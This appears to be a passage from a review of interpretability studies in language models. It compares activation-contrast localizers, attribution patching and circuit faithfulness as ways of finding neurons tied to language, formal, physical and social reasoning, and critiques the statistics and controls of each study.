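Jamaa and colleagues applied AlKhamissi and colleagues' localizers for theory of mind and mathematics (comparing hard sums with easy ones) to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%. They drew the random set 15 times for each model. They then tested the language models on three false-belief benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark, and the vision-language models on two benchmarks with pictures.

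Removing the top units did not cause a significantly greater loss than removing the random or bottom ones. On MATH, which has 4,914 four-choice questions, removing the bottom units caused a significantly greater loss than removing either of the other sets.

That second result is less surprising given that the lowest t-values are negative. The bottom units are therefore more active on easy sums than on hard ones, although Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active or least involved. A unit that represents small numbers could be among them, and a model may well need it for mathematics. Since the sign of a unit's activity is arbitrary in such models, the bottom of the ranking is as good a place as the top to look for relevant units. Units with t-values near zero would have made a better inactive control. This does not explain why removing the top units did no more harm than removing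 random ones.

Jamaa and colleagues also removed the mathematics units and tested theory of mind. On all three benchmarks, scores fell more on average than after removing the theory-of-mind units. This may be because the two localizers differed in size. The theory-of-mind localizer had only 20 stories, so its top 1% of units may be little better than a random 1%. The mathematics localizer had 200 sums, so its ranking is less noisy, and its top units may matter for answering questions of any kind. The models had to reply with a single letter, and a model that stops doing so will score badly on every benchmark.

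The study could also have missed modest effects. A paired t-test across 11 models has 80% power only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times its standard deviation between models, or about 1.7 times with 5 models. The results are still evidence against using these localizers in practice to find units that matter for one ability. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of stimuli. They also suggest adding a contrast between 48 stories about people in pain and 48 versions with the pain removed, then keeping the units that both contrasts select. This would be a conjunction.

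### Estimating every unit's effect at once

Measuring each unit's effect directly takes a separate run of the model for every unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It starts from two versions of a question with different right answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is). For each unit,

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

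The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer changes as the unit's activity changes. If the activity is 2.0 on the original and 0.5 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.2, the attribution is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Swapping in the alternative activity should then lower the preference by about 0.3. The attribution is near zero if the unit's activity is about the same on both versions or if the answer doesn't depend on the unit.

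The sign of the unit's activity no longer matters. A unit that is less active on the original and has a negative gradient gets a positive score, because its lower activity helps the model choose the right answer. A unit with positive scores in two tasks therefore helps in both, even if its activity goes up in one and down in the other.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the preference changes at a constant rate. If a later part of the network hardly reacts to small changes but would react to the full swap, the gradient is close to zero and the method misses the unit's effect. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two versions.

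### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Pengrui Han and colleagues used attribution patching to look for separate systems inside language models. They gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that neuroscientists link to different brain networks. Each question was paired with a minimally different one. In a social task, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the model says how Ali feels. In a physical task, a flashlight points at charcoal or at a shiny knife, and the model says whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. Han and colleagues used only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly, and only tasks where it did so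 at least 60% of the time.

For each task, they listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model, and measured the overlap between lists. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model did another task, in all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. The replacement activity came from the other version of the question the model was answering. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy:

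| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Jaccard index within the domain | Jaccard index with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
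| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

If two lists are the same size and their Jaccard index is J, they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their neurons. Two tasks in the same domain, with an index of 12.9%, therefore share about 23% of their neurons, and tasks in different domains, with an index of 3.0%, share about 6%. Random lists would share 0.1%.

The ablations test specificity better than most because the comparison neurons, which come from other domains, all matter for something. Removing them did little harm, so general damage can't explain the pattern.

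#### How much formal reasoning drives the average

The 25.9-point loss is an average over pairs of tasks, and larger domains have many more pairs. Formal reasoning accounts for 380 (20 × 19) of the 580 ordered within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points, and leaving out formal reasoning lowers it to 14.3.

In the supplement, the within-domain losses for single models range from 18.2 to 26.4 points and average 23.5, so the effect isn't due to one unusual model. But these figures also count pairs, and formal reasoning influences them in the same way. The weighting makes a clear difference for Qwen2.5 32B, whose loss is 24.0 points in the comparison of models but 18.3 in a comparison of different cut-offs. The lower figure matches the equal-weight average of its four domains.

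The evidence for separation is weakest for social reasoning. Removing the social neurons harmed other social tasks more than it harmed the other domains, but not significantly (p = 0.074). Removing them also did not harm social tasks significantly more than removing the neurons of other domains did (p = 0.146). The claim that all four domains are causally separate is a conjunction, so its p-value is the largest of the four. Bonferroni's method for "at least three of four" gives 2 × 0.021 = 0.042 for the first comparison and 2 × 0.027 = 0.054 for the second. The data support separation in about three domains, and more data might settle the fourth.

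#### Whether any neuron serves a whole domain

All these results concern pairs of tasks, so they don't show whether any neuron is used by every task in a domain. The nine social tasks include three on emotions, two on beliefs and goals, two on interactions and relations, and two on norms. If tasks within each group used identical neurons and tasks in different groups shared none, 12 of the 72 ordered pairs (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) would have a Jaccard index of 100% and the rest 0%, for an average of 17%. That is about twice the observed 8.6%, even though no neuron would be used by more than three tasks.

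Real sharing was probably broader, at least in formal reasoning, where Han and colleagues report that arithmetic and code shared more neurons than tasks from different domains did. But they ablated each task's full list of neurons separately, and never removed only the neurons common to a domain.

Even a single task may not have a stable set of neurons. In smaller models, Li and Subramani listed the top 10% of neurons for each question separately. Neurons that appeared on the lists for at least half of a task's questions made up only about 4% of a typical question's list. A task's overall list may therefore combine neurons that matter for different questions.

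To test for neurons that serve a whole domain, a researcher could hold out each of the nine social tasks in turn and ablate only the neurons with significantly positive attributions in all of the other eight. The extra loss on the held-out task should be significant in all nine cases.

#### GPT-2 and the wording of the tasks

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the overlap might reflect the questions' topic. Han and colleagues checked this in two ways.

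Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other three domains, where guessing would give 25% and the model usually gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains, but the standardised difference was only 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in every large model. Without the language tasks, the standardised difference fell to 0.17. They conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks.

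GPT-2 shows that the questions and the method don't produce the full pattern in every network. It is a less convincing control for wording, because attribution patching can detect little in a model that can't tell "won" from "lost" in these questions. A larger model might group the tasks by topic as well as by the reasoning they require. Models of intermediate size, which can do some of the reasoning tasks, would be more informative.

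The second check compared the neuron overlap with four measures of how similar the prompts were. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by each measure and scored the agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Basis for the clusters | Agreement with the domains | Same-domain effect after allowing for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | n/a |
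| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| The input embeddings of Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The last column gives the extra overlap between tasks in the same domain, in standard deviations, after controlling for how similar their prompts are. It comes from regressions on all 1,035 pairs of tasks. All four effects are significant, so wording alone doesn't explain the result. But with sentence embeddings, which capture meaning best, the effect is only about a third as large as with the other measures. A better measure of meaning might reduce it further.

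The prompt format could also explain some of the overlap, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two solved examples before the question. Neurons that respond only to the layout get attributions near zero, because the layout is the same in both versions of a question. But neurons that carry the answer only in this layout would still appear on all seven lists. Rewriting a few of the physical tasks without the examples would test for such neurons.

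### Grammar and other uses of language

Hanna and colleagues had already looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five "formal" tasks with five "functional" ones. The formal tasks concern the form of language, such as verb agreement and word categories, so they correspond to Han and colleagues' language domain, not to formal reasoning. The functional tasks include tracking objects in boxes and naming capital cities.

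They also asked a different causal question. An ablation tests whether some components are necessary for a task, whereas Hanna and colleagues looked for components that are sufficient. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when everything outside it received activity from a prompt with a different answer. Their measure, faithfulness, is

F = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (intact model's score − score with everything replaced)

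If the intact model scores 4, the fully replaced model −4 and the circuit 2.8, then F = 6.8/8 = 0.85. To compare two tasks, they ran one task's circuit on the other task:

| Pair of tasks | Median Jaccard index | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 (one for each direction) |

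The faithfulness scores distinguish the two groups better than the overlap, which barely separates them. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by these scores, the formal tasks formed their own group. They regard this as evidence of some separation between formal and functional mechanisms, but not of one shared set of components for language. The scores are low even within a group. A typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the performance on another formal task, so it is hard to say that the two tasks share a mechanism.

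Every circuit included all the MLP blocks, so every MLP block would have passed a block-level conjunction test across these tasks. Yet removing the connections common to every circuit lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Han and colleagues found a more unified language domain, perhaps partly because their tasks were more alike. Three of their eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun, and these three make up six of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks. If they used identical neurons and no other language tasks shared any, the average Jaccard index would be 6/56 ≈ 10.7%, slightly above the 9.9% they found. The ablation results are harder to explain this way, because even a total loss of accuracy in those six pairs would lower average accuracy by only 10.7 points, about half the observed 20.4. The ablations must therefore have harmed other language tasks too.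 The two studies also differ in model size, component type and list size, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

### Why activation contrasts and attributions disagree

In Jamaa and colleagues' study, ablating units chosen by a contrast in activity had no specific effect, while in Han and colleagues' study, ablating neurons chosen by attribution had a large one. The simplest explanation is that a contrast does not measure how the rest of the network uses a unit's output. Suppose one unit differs by 3 between the conditions and has a gradient of 0, and another differs by 0.3 and has a gradient of 0.5. The contrast ranks the first higher, although only the second affects the answer. Wang, Hu and Jiang argue that ranking neurons by how active they are produces many false positives, because later attention heads may filter out what a neuron writes.

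The comparisons also differ. False-belief and false-photograph stories differ in topic, and hard and easy sums differ in difficulty. Han and colleagues' paired questions differ in the right answer, so their method finds neurons that carry information about the answer, which are almost certain to affect accuracy. These neurons may be only a late part of the process that produces the answer, and the method misses any neuron that is equally necessary for both versions of a question.

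Part of the disagreement comes from the replacement activity. Jamaa and colleagues used zeros. Han and colleagues repeated their ablations in Qwen2.5 32B with all three kinds of replacement, with these losses in percentage points:

| Domain | Other version of the question | Average | Zero | Zero, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
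| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The damage stays mostly within the domain whichever replacement they use, which supports their claim of separate systems. But setting the social neurons to zero lowers scores on other social tasks by only 1.5 points. A study of 11 models could easily miss an effect of that size, so the two studies agree more on social reasoning than their main conclusions suggest.

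Attribution methods alone can't settle whether removing the shared units harms every task, because different methods give different results. Li and Subramani scored the same heads and MLP blocks with integrated gradients and relevance patching, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The choice of method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for a given task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

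A fair comparison would rank the same neurons in the same models once by contrast and once by each attribution method, remove the same number from the top of each list, and use the same replacement activity and benchmarks. The better ranking would be the one where removing the top units causes an extra loss in every target task and a negligible loss in the controls.
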